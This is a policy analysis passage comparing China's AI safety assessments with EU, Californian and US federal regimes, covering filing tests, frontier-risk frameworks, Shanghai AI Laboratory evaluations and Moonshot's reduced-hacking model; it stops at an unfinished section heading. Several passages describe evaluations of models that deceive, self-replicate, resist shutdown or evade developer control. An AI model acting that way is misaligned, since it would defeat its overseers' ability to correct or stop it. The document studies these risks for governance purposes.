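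In October 2025, China's legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law, adding Article 20, under which the state will support AI research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article belongs to a chapter on what the state will support and promote. It gives AI developers no new duties and does not mention particular dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

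TC260's emergency-response guidelines, from September 2025, are more practical. Companies are to prepare response teams, run drills, monitor their models in real time, and report significant incidents to regulators. The guidelines cover harmful content, leaked or corrupted data, and attacks on the AI system. They sort incidents into four levels of severity, the most serious of which includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. One example of a content incident is a model that teaches hacking. Concordia AI found no mention of loss of control or of dangerous misuse apart from cyberattacks, though it thinks the reporting channels could later be used for such cases.

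The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. They may be right, but officials who classify a wave of false news as the most serious kind of AI incident could have listed AI without considering biological weapons.

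Zhang and colleagues are less hopeful about catastrophic risk, the question that matters most for recognition. Their June 2026 survey found that China's existing measures mainly target content and security harms, and it recommended that regulators begin to require evaluations of catastrophic risk. The announcement of Framework 3.0 three months later creates no such requirement. Binding rules may come sooner for agents. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the government is turning its principles into concrete rules that leave decisions to the user. Such rules might stop an agent from spending someone's money without permission, but they wouldn't necessarily show whether the underlying model could evade its developer's control.

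A new test at the filing stage would also miss some models. Chinese legal scholars and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek explain in a *Science* article, summarized by Concordia AI, that Chinese rules exempt research and the open release of models. They recommend "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because people could misuse open ones in extreme ways. Unless the exemption changes, a company that publishes a model's weights without running a public service could avoid the test.

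### A roadmap, diplomacy or a lesser concern?

Sheehan and Singer read Framework 2.0 mainly as a plan for China's own regulators. The CAC launched it at China Cybersecurity Week, an annual domestic event, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China promoted a different AI initiative. The call for a grading standard followed almost immediately. Sheehan and Singer also expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States has with the voluntary framework from its standards agency, NIST. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* offers the related explanation that the CAC has become cautious about new binding rules and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. It treats version 2.0 as practical instructions, whereas version 1.0 was a declaration.

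Labelling would probably have gone ahead without the Framework, though Sheehan and Singer cite it as an example of the Framework's record of producing domestic standards. The Interim Measures already required labels in 2023, a year before the first Framework. Tests for weapons or loss of control would be better evidence of the Framework's influence, because no earlier Chinese rule required them.

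Some evidence supports reading the Framework as diplomacy. TC260 wrote the first version to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and all three versions have official English texts. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, presents version 2.0 as a sign of China's commitment to multilateral cooperation. Version 3.0 came out shortly before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, and a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* connects the two events. But the Framework also contains technical advice that foreign diplomats would have little use for. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures in version 2.0, including one on returning a faulty model to an earlier version. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China wants to lead by example but is not preparing for any specific international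 agreement. If they are right, a Western government that hopes to recognize part of a Chinese assessment can't assume that TC260 wrote the Framework with such recognition in mind.

The third reading is that Chinese officials care about catastrophic risk but care more about content and economic growth. Sheehan and Singer largely share this view. It is compatible with their first point, because a domestic plan can rank its priorities. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful technology they can govern, while Americans debate whether it threatens humanity. The filing system's record fits this reading best. Two years after the first Framework, a Chinese company still has to test whether its chatbot insults people because of their age, but not whether it can help someone make a weapon.

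Technical difficulty explains some of this delay. Listing forbidden subjects is fairly easy, but the science of measuring dangerous capabilities is immature everywhere, and Sheehan and Singer think China's evaluations of frontier risks lag behind American ones. Regulators might reasonably wait for better tests, but they could meanwhile require each developer to state in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them, as Zhang and colleagues propose. That wouldn't require agreement on a single test, so the lack of one does not fully explain why China's regulators haven't acted.

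Chinese interest in loss of control may still prove durable, because it does not depend on Western worries about human extinction. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. The security establishment has taken up the subject too. Concordia AI reports that Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, warned of losing control over advanced AI in an interview that was otherwise sharply critical of the United States. A Party official concerned about the Party's hold on power and a European regulator concerned about public safety could want the same test of whether a model resists being shut down.

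## What frontier risk tests do Chinese developers and institutes run?

Some Chinese institutes test for catastrophic risks, although the filing system doesn't require them to. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has tested models for hacking skill, deception and the ability to copy themselves. Concordia AI tracks similar risks across Chinese and American models. The developers Z.AI and Moonshot AI have each described the precautions they took before releasing a recent open-weight model. A Western government would therefore have some work to recognize, but most of it is either research by bodies that can't stop a release or a company's account of its own product.

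To rely on a frontier risk test, a foreign regulator would need to see the method, so that its own laboratory could repeat it. The tester should be independent of the developer and must have tried hard to draw out dangerous abilities. The result must also come before release, especially for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

### The Shanghai framework

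Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 and a second edition in July 2026. The second edition is voluntary for developers and separate from TC260's document, which is also called "Framework 2.0". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion from Concordia AI and Z.AI, explains how the framework's thresholds work and adapts them to open-weight models.

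A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model may be approaching one. The second edition has red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Assessors judge where a model falls relative to these lines by considering what it can do, who might misuse it and where it will run. For example, a model that finds flaws in hospital software is more worrying if criminals can run it unmonitored than if the developer sees every request and can close accounts.

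The assessor then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | Advice for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation, then monitor feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra safeguards | Restrict or stage the release, for example by admitting vetted researchers first |
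| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

The same test score can put an open model in a higher zone than a closed one, because the developer can't block misuse of an open model after release and an attacker can undo its safety training with a small number of harmful examples. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower capability thresholds for open models. They also want assessors to weigh all the factors together instead of setting a separate test for each. Two honest assessors could then choose different zones from the same results, so a Western government that accepted the zone would be relying on the Chinese assessor's judgement as well as the test results.

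### What the laboratory's tests found

Shanghai AI Lab first applied the framework in July 2025. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. None of the recent frontier models in the study crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone.

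The biological and chemical results were less clear. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and said it would need to study the threats in more detail to be sure. A regulator worried about biological weapons would therefore have reason to ask for more tests.

The newest edition, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), came out in February and covers five areas, none of which is biology or chemistry. It makes several tests harder. The laboratory used more complex hacking scenarios and measured how well one AI model could persuade another. For deception, it added an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly much more widely. For self-replication, it tested whether a model could copy itself when computing resources were scarce. It also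 studied whether agents become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools, and it tested countermeasures.

These reports do fairly well on published methods and on independence, since the laboratory tests other organizations' models, though a regulator would want someone else to test the models the laboratory builds itself. They are weakest on timing, because the laboratory mostly studies models that are already public. This helps researchers follow trends but comes too late to inform the decision to release a particular model.

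Concordia AI's monitoring platform has the same limitation but covers biology and chemistry. It gives models a risk index in four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest index in each area reached a record over one year, rising by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The GPT and Claude families' indices stayed low. Those families include some of the most capable models, so the index evidently depends on safeguards as well as ability.

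In August 2026 Concordia AI announced that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a regulator would need to check how much of the rise came from changes in the tests. In May, Concordia AI had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not.

By the end of 2024, Concordia AI had counted more than 40 Chinese AI safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed institutes had published tests of frontier risks. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led a more recent benchmark, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A large state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The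 think tank's willingness to publish this unflattering result is modest evidence against the idea that Chinese testers publish only reassuring findings.

### How hard the testers try

A test that only asks a model questions, as the filing test does, can miss what a determined user would get out of the model. Tse and colleagues explain that such tests set a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

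A tester can get closer to the true limit by acting like an attacker who has the weights. The tester retrains the model to be as useful as possible for a dangerous task, measures what it can then do, and compares the result with tools people can already get. If the retrained model adds little to those tools, releasing it adds little risk. OpenAI researchers published such an experiment in August 2025, retraining open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under hostile retraining a necessary step before an open release. They also want the developer to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the model, such as new training data or tools, which would help a foreign regulator be sure that earlier results still apply.

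Their example of a careful release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, from August 2026. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened it to more users through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A regulator would want this timing. But the testers were Z.AI's partners, and Z.AI employees helped write the document that cites the release as an example. A regulator would still need to see what the partners tried and what they found.

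The main framework covers loss of control, but the companion leaves it out because its contributors found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes that risk worse. A developer that used only the companion might test thoroughly for hacking and biological risks but never check whether its model resists being shut down.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several Western governments have set up AI safety institutes to study and test advanced models. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 around the time of an AI summit in Paris and gave other governments a Chinese body to talk to. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) observes that China was outside the international network of such institutes when the network began, and that it had been uncertain whether China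 would join their testing exercises.

Its Chinese name translates more literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and "network" is the better description because it connects existing institutions. These include Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers*, trace it to a group of leading Chinese AI experts and consider its creation pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI.

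The association can bring relevant people together. Tsinghua University describes a workshop with more than 70 participants, including visitors from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. The association said it would continue its research on frontier safety evaluation and promote safety standards.

A state institute that tests models has its own technical staff and arrangements with developers to examine models, sometimes before release. The association relies on its members instead, and institutes such as Shanghai AI Laboratory publish the main Chinese test reports in their own names. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) conclude in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the association faces obstacles in turning its ambitions into influence.

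A foreign government therefore has no obvious partner for recognition. The CAC, which can keep a chatbot off the market, doesn't require tests for catastrophic risk. The association's members can run such tests but can't block a release. If Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a model could help make a pathogen, it could publish the result and warn the developer, but it couldn't order a delay. A Western regulator could still use the laboratory's findings as evidence, but recognition would be harder because no Chinese authority would have endorsed them.

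### What companies have promised and published

Western and Chinese companies made similar-sounding promises in 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, developers from several countries agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, define which severe risks it considered intolerable and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model at all (MLex, 2025). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the organizers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and few signed, though not necessarily for lack of interest.

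In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works with CAICT. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* lists the main promises as setting up safety teams, testing models rigorously, protecting data and infrastructure, being more transparent and supporting safety research. Elmgren and colleagues find these promises similar to the Seoul commitments. But the promises in AGORA's summary don't include setting thresholds or holding back a dangerous model. A company could keep a promise to test "rigorously" by running more of the content tests it already needs for filing.

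Several signatories, including DeepSeek, disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the commitments. By then MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had also joined the Seoul commitments. Published thresholds remained rare. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frontier safety policies as of about late 2025. The list includes South Korea's Naver and Abu Dhabi's G42 but no company from mainland China, not even MiniMax. Similarly, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, names a safety framework for each of five Western developers but none for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud.

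Z.AI has made the most progress since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits it with sharing more about how it assesses risk, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. The companion framework followed in November 2026, but it recommends practices to developers in general and does not commit Z.AI to its own thresholds. DeepSeek instead submitted its account of the R1 model to the scientific journal *Nature*, where outside experts reviewed it. Their review was more independent than a launch announcement, but *Nature* published the article in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released the weights.

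Western companies' evaluations also have weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that company evaluations in general cover too narrow a range of risks and that external reviews are "far from independent". A Western regulator that rejected every Chinese test for these reasons would also have to reject much of the evidence it receives at home.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it had deliberately made worse at hacking because it planned to publish the weights. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a news report, the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the simulated tasks it practised on, while keeping its general coding skills.

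Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model tries to exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

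The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, because the cuts removed only about a sixth of the roughly 57 percentage points that the new training would otherwise have added to the score. One reason may be that skill at writing and repairing code also helps with breaking into software. Another is that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so filtering the new training material could not remove what K3 had already learned. Tse and colleagues consider filtering most durable when developers do it before a model's initial training.

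Moonshot said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release. Judged against the DeepSeek model, it succeeded, because the released version scores lower than DeepSeek's, while the unfiltered version would have scored higher. Comparing a new model with what is already available makes sense, because a release adds little danger if attackers can download something better. But the acceptable level of hacking ability then rises whenever a stronger model comes out, so if DeepSeek published one next month, Moonshot could allow more hacking ability in its next release. A regulator with a fixed threshold might decide that 81% was too high regardless of what DeepSeek had released.

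One unusual strength of the Kimi case as evidence for a regulator is that Moonshot trained a version without the cuts and published both scores, so outsiders can see what the precaution did and did not achieve. The announcement is weaker on method and independence. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises its frankness about hacking but points out that it is a launch post with no technical report behind it. Moonshot also designed and ran the test and reported the scores itself. The 81% applies to the model as released, but an attacker could retrain it on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. The unfiltered version's score suggests that this might restore at least nine or ten points.

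Moonshot announced the results on the day it opened the model to customers, up to twelve days before the weights were due. This gave outside testers a short time to try the model before the release of the weights made it impossible to withdraw, but not enough time for a government to carry out a full evaluation and negotiate changes.

### Are Chinese and Western methods converging?

Chinese specialists now describe the problem much as British and American ones do. The Shanghai framework has thresholds and early warnings for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Z.AI staged a release around safety tests, and Tse and colleagues recommend a method that OpenAI researchers have used. Western experts also take part in the Chinese work. The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with a co-lead from the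 University of Cambridge and contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the French safety organization SaferAI. For risks with widespread and irreversible consequences, the report calls for dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment and thresholds set in advance. It also calls for countries to coordinate their tests so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable", which is close to what Western recognition would require.

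The case against convergence is that specialists can agree on a method that most companies don't use. Z.AI's staged release and Moonshot's hacking test are recent, and Moonshot's test covers only one danger. The 17 signatories of the 2024 commitments have no duty to do the same. The World Internet Conference's contributors rank misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as today's most pressing concerns, and treat catastrophic risk as a subject for forward-looking study. The think tank that tested coding models likewise gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Companies that hear this from official circles have little reason to pay for expensive voluntary tests.

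The second case describes current practice better, but the methods exist, and a government could require them without inventing new ones. China may be starting to do so. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to let companies release basic models freely, put frontier capabilities through a security review and keep the most sensitive models inside the country. If that review included tests like those of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese authority would for the first time have to act on the results. The results could also become harder for foreigners to see, since a state has reason to keep the findings of a national security review secret.

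## What do Western assessments protect, and where do they overlap with China's?

Western governments assess AI for different purposes. The EU wants to prevent catastrophes and protect fundamental rights. California's law on frontier models covers only catastrophes, and US federal officials have concentrated on cyberattacks. China's compulsory assessment overlaps with Western law mainly on everyday harms, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. On catastrophic risk, Western rules overlap mostly with voluntary Chinese guidance.

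### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though the Code is voluntary and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission published the final text in July 2025, and the duties took effect that August. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026.

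A developer that signs the Code must always assess four risks:

- **Weapons:** the model makes it much easier to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or makes such an attack much worse.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on a power grid.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
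- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Before putting a model on the market, the developer works out how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model, and compares the results with criteria it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and reassesses the model. The testers must be able to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it. For example, if a likely attacker could retrain the model, the testers should retrain it too.

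China sets a 90% pass mark. Under the Code, each developer instead decides how much risk is acceptable and justifies its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. A Chinese filing report would therefore lack most of what the office needs, even on a subject that interested both sides. The two systems also differ in scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints the Code with a statement by its lead drafters, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. In China, more than a thousand services have completed filing.

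### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American law on frontier AI safety, has a narrower aim. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an alert from a law firm. The full text is available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

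- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's definition leaves out manipulation of voters. It also seems to leave out cyberattacks that a person closely supervises, whereas the EU counts help for human attackers as a cyber risk. A test of how much a model helps a skilled hacker would therefore be relevant under the EU's rules but might fall outside California's law.

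California requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they set danger thresholds and use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the law doesn't set a safety level that models must reach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

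California may soon go further. In November 2026 a state report recommended that the government set baseline standards, require independent testing and gain the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are still proposals, and for now "nothing requires labs to be audited" (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Moses adds that a Justice Department task force targets California's AI laws, so federal opposition could limit what the state does next.

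SB 53 contains a small recognition clause. California's emergency office can let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, provided that the federal rules are "substantially equivalent" or stricter and address catastrophic risk. The clause doesn't cover foreign rules. Even between two American governments, it limits recognition to incident reporting and requires a shared aim.

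A developer can prepare one document for both California and the EU. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) marks which passages come from the EU's Code and which from California's SB 53. The developer tries to meet both sets of requirements, so neither government has to recognize the other's assessment. A Chinese developer could also write such a document.

Sharing a list of risks doesn't give Western developers a shared standard, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Two Western developers could therefore run the same test for weapons-related capabilities, get the same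 result and make opposite decisions about release.

### Federal testing in the United States

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mainly with hacking. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

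The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, decides which models cross the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the same official set the standard and apply it without outside checks. The White House finalized the voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) came out in September. This secrecy hinders American recognition of foreign tests, because no foreign government, even a close ally, can show that its tests are equivalent to a threshold it can't see.

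Federal work extends beyond hacking. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests that helps government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it came from a partnership with CAISSI, the federal government's AI testing centre. Foreign laboratories can repeat a published test more easily than a classified one, but agencies can use DualChem without requiring any developer to pass it.

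### Fundamental rights and ideological neutrality

The EU also protects interests largely unrelated to catastrophe. Besides the four named risks, developers who follow the Code must look for risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, threats to free expression, and "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. A model's tendency to insult older people would rarely qualify, because much weaker models can do the same. The AI Act deals with everyday discrimination mainly through its separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants.

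The US government has a political aim of its own. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. The order applies only to what the government buys, so a company can still sell the public a model with a strong political slant. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Advanced AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, published by New Space Economy in June 2026, still listed unbiased AI in federal procurement among the administration's policies.

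### Sorting China's 31 risks

The 31 risks that Chinese companies test with their question banks fall roughly into three groups, based on how a Western government would probably view them.

| Likely Western view | Risks on the Chinese list | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Western law usually protects the same interest | All the risks of discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights and failures in sensitive services | 23 |
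| The wording is familiar but the meaning differs | Terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, other content that the law forbids | 5 |
| Western governments would refuse to enforce the rule | Subverting the state or the socialist system, harming national interests or the country's image, threatening national unity and social stability | 3 |

Most entries on the Chinese list protect interests such as privacy and fair treatment, and have little to do with the political system. Fraud has no entry of its own, but the entries on business ethics and unfair competition cover part of it.

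Yet frontier regulators in the West have little use for these 23 results. SB 53 doesn't cover the harms being tested, and the EU Code covers them only when they are specific to advanced models. Data protection authorities, equality bodies and courts handle most of these harms, usually by examining what a company did to a real person. A regulator investigating a bank, for example, would want to know whether its AI rejected older borrowers, which a low rate of insults about age in a chatbot's answers wouldn't show.

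Words such as "extremism" are harder to compare because each government decides what they cover. A 2017 regulation in Xinjiang, a region in western China, lists face veils and "abnormal" beards as signs of extremism, though most Western governments would treat them as religious expression. "False information" is hard to compare for the same reason. Chinese content rules could prohibit an accurate account of the 1989 crackdown in Beijing and allow a false official one. A Western regulator would need to read the questions and the marked answers before using a score on either subject.

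The tests for the remaining three risks protect the state and its political system. A Western government couldn't require them without enforcing China's political limits, which American courts would probably not allow. A high score could count against a model in Washington, where officials test Chinese models for Beijing's political narratives. One entry covers harm to national security, which Western governments also try to prevent, but combines it with harm to the country's image. The standard has no separate pass mark for either, so a regulator can't accept the security result and ignore the rest.

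### Catastrophic risks in Framework 2.0

The two sides agree more closely on catastrophic risks. The table compares the three Western systems with TC260's Framework 2.0. Version 3.0 keeps the same main categories.

| Risk | EU Code | SB 53 | US federal testing | Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The same four, if the model gives expert-level help | A chemistry benchmark | Nuclear, biological and chemical |
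| Cyberattacks | Large and sophisticated attacks | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Classified tests | Misuse of AI for attacks |
| Loss of control | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model evades its developer or user | Not in the June 2026 order | AI competes with people for control |
| Manipulation | Distorting the beliefs of many people or key decision-makers | Not included | Not in the June 2026 order | Mainly a matter of content and public opinion |
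| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Binding | Voluntary for developers | Guidance |

Western and Chinese assessments overlap on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A laboratory would not need to settle any political question before testing whether a model resists being shut down. Cyberattacks are slightly more complicated, because governments want to stop criminals from using AI to hack but may want to use it that way themselves.

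Manipulation, like extremism and false information, is a risk that the two sides describe in similar words. The EU worries that it could undermine democratic processes, while TC260 has warned of threats to "ideological security". Both sides could use the same experiment to measure how much a model changes people's opinions, but they would disagree about which changes were harmful. Western governments would refuse to protect ideological security as Chinese officials understand it.

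### A comparison of 44 documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared American and Chinese positions more systematically. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Sixteen came from companies, including reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the others came from governments, though the Chinese set also included two draft laws by legal scholars. They read every document in its original language and selected 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They labelled each passage with the risks and policies it discussed, then graded the overlap on each subject.

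| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems, too little transparency for users | Using AI to improve safety, consulting different groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, discrimination, weak cybersecurity, lack of robustness, lack of explainability | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on data and computing power, liability, pilot projects |

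Privacy is a surprising exception, since both sides list it as a concern. Siddiqui and colleagues did not examine China's general privacy law, which may explain part of the result. The weak overlap on risk assessments matters more for recognition, because two governments can worry about the same danger and still disagree about how a company should identify and measure it.

Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong overlap" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a subject of concern. But a safety benchmark from CAICT, the Chinese government think tank, put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI instead addressed how much a model would help someone make a weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet.

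These approaches can give opposite results for the same model. A chatbot that repeats a dangerous fact from a chemistry textbook may fail a content test but add almost no risk. SB 53 expressly excludes information that is already public in much the same form. Another chatbot might pass the content test because it never produces a forbidden sentence, yet be more dangerous than the first because it helps a chemist past a difficult step by answering a series of harmless-looking questions.

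American and Chinese documents also treat discrimination differently. American ones often discuss decisions about real people and the duties of whoever makes them. Chinese companies mention biased decisions too, but the developer Baichuan acknowledges that its models may not fully account for biases that matter outside China. American documents favour outside auditors, while Chinese ones tend to offer them as an option for companies that can't audit themselves.

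The study is a better guide to mid-2024 than to current law. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and many of these were from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese evidence of concern about weapons included the sentence in TC260-003 that the later national standard omits. The researchers also left out state laws and did not formally measure how consistently they labelled the passages. Since the study, SB 53 and Framework 2.0 have probably brought the two countries closer on catastrophic risk, though only SB 53 binds companies.

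### Do both sides regulate political speech?

For hate speech, terrorism and false information, it is largely true that Western governments control political speech too and that China merely does more of it. The EU Code directs developers to consider hateful, radicalising and false content, and Germany makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust. The American order on ideological neutrality uses the government's buying power to influence how models answer political questions, and officials could call a view biased because they disliked it. China's standard also limits how often a model may refuse ordinary questions, including some about the political system.

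The overlap is much weaker for the three risks that protect the state. The EU Code lists freedom of expression among the interests AI might harm, but China's list of 31 risks does not. The EU wants to stop manipulation partly so that citizens can choose their government freely, whereas China's ban on inciting subversion of the socialist system protects the existing government from that choice.

Western measures also leave developers much more freedom. The EU Code contains no bank of political questions that a model must refuse, and an American company that ignores the neutrality order loses government customers but can still offer its service to the public. In China, a service must pass the content test before it can open to the public.

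Even if the difference were only one of degree, recognition would be no easier. Two governments can run the same kind of political test and want opposite answers, so each would still have to grade the answers itself. If a model is asked whether Taiwan is a country and explains the arguments on both sides, an American agency looking for neutrality might accept that answer, while a Chinese assessor might mark it as a threat to national unity.

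## How do Western governments treat Chinese models and test results now?

No Western government is publicly known to accept a Chinese AI safety assessment in place of its own, even for a single test, so the problem of how to grade the political answers in a Chinese report has not come up in practice. Western governments ban some Chinese models from government computers, test others themselves, and talk to Beijing about AI accidents. China does not accept Western assessments either.

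### The order against DeepSeek

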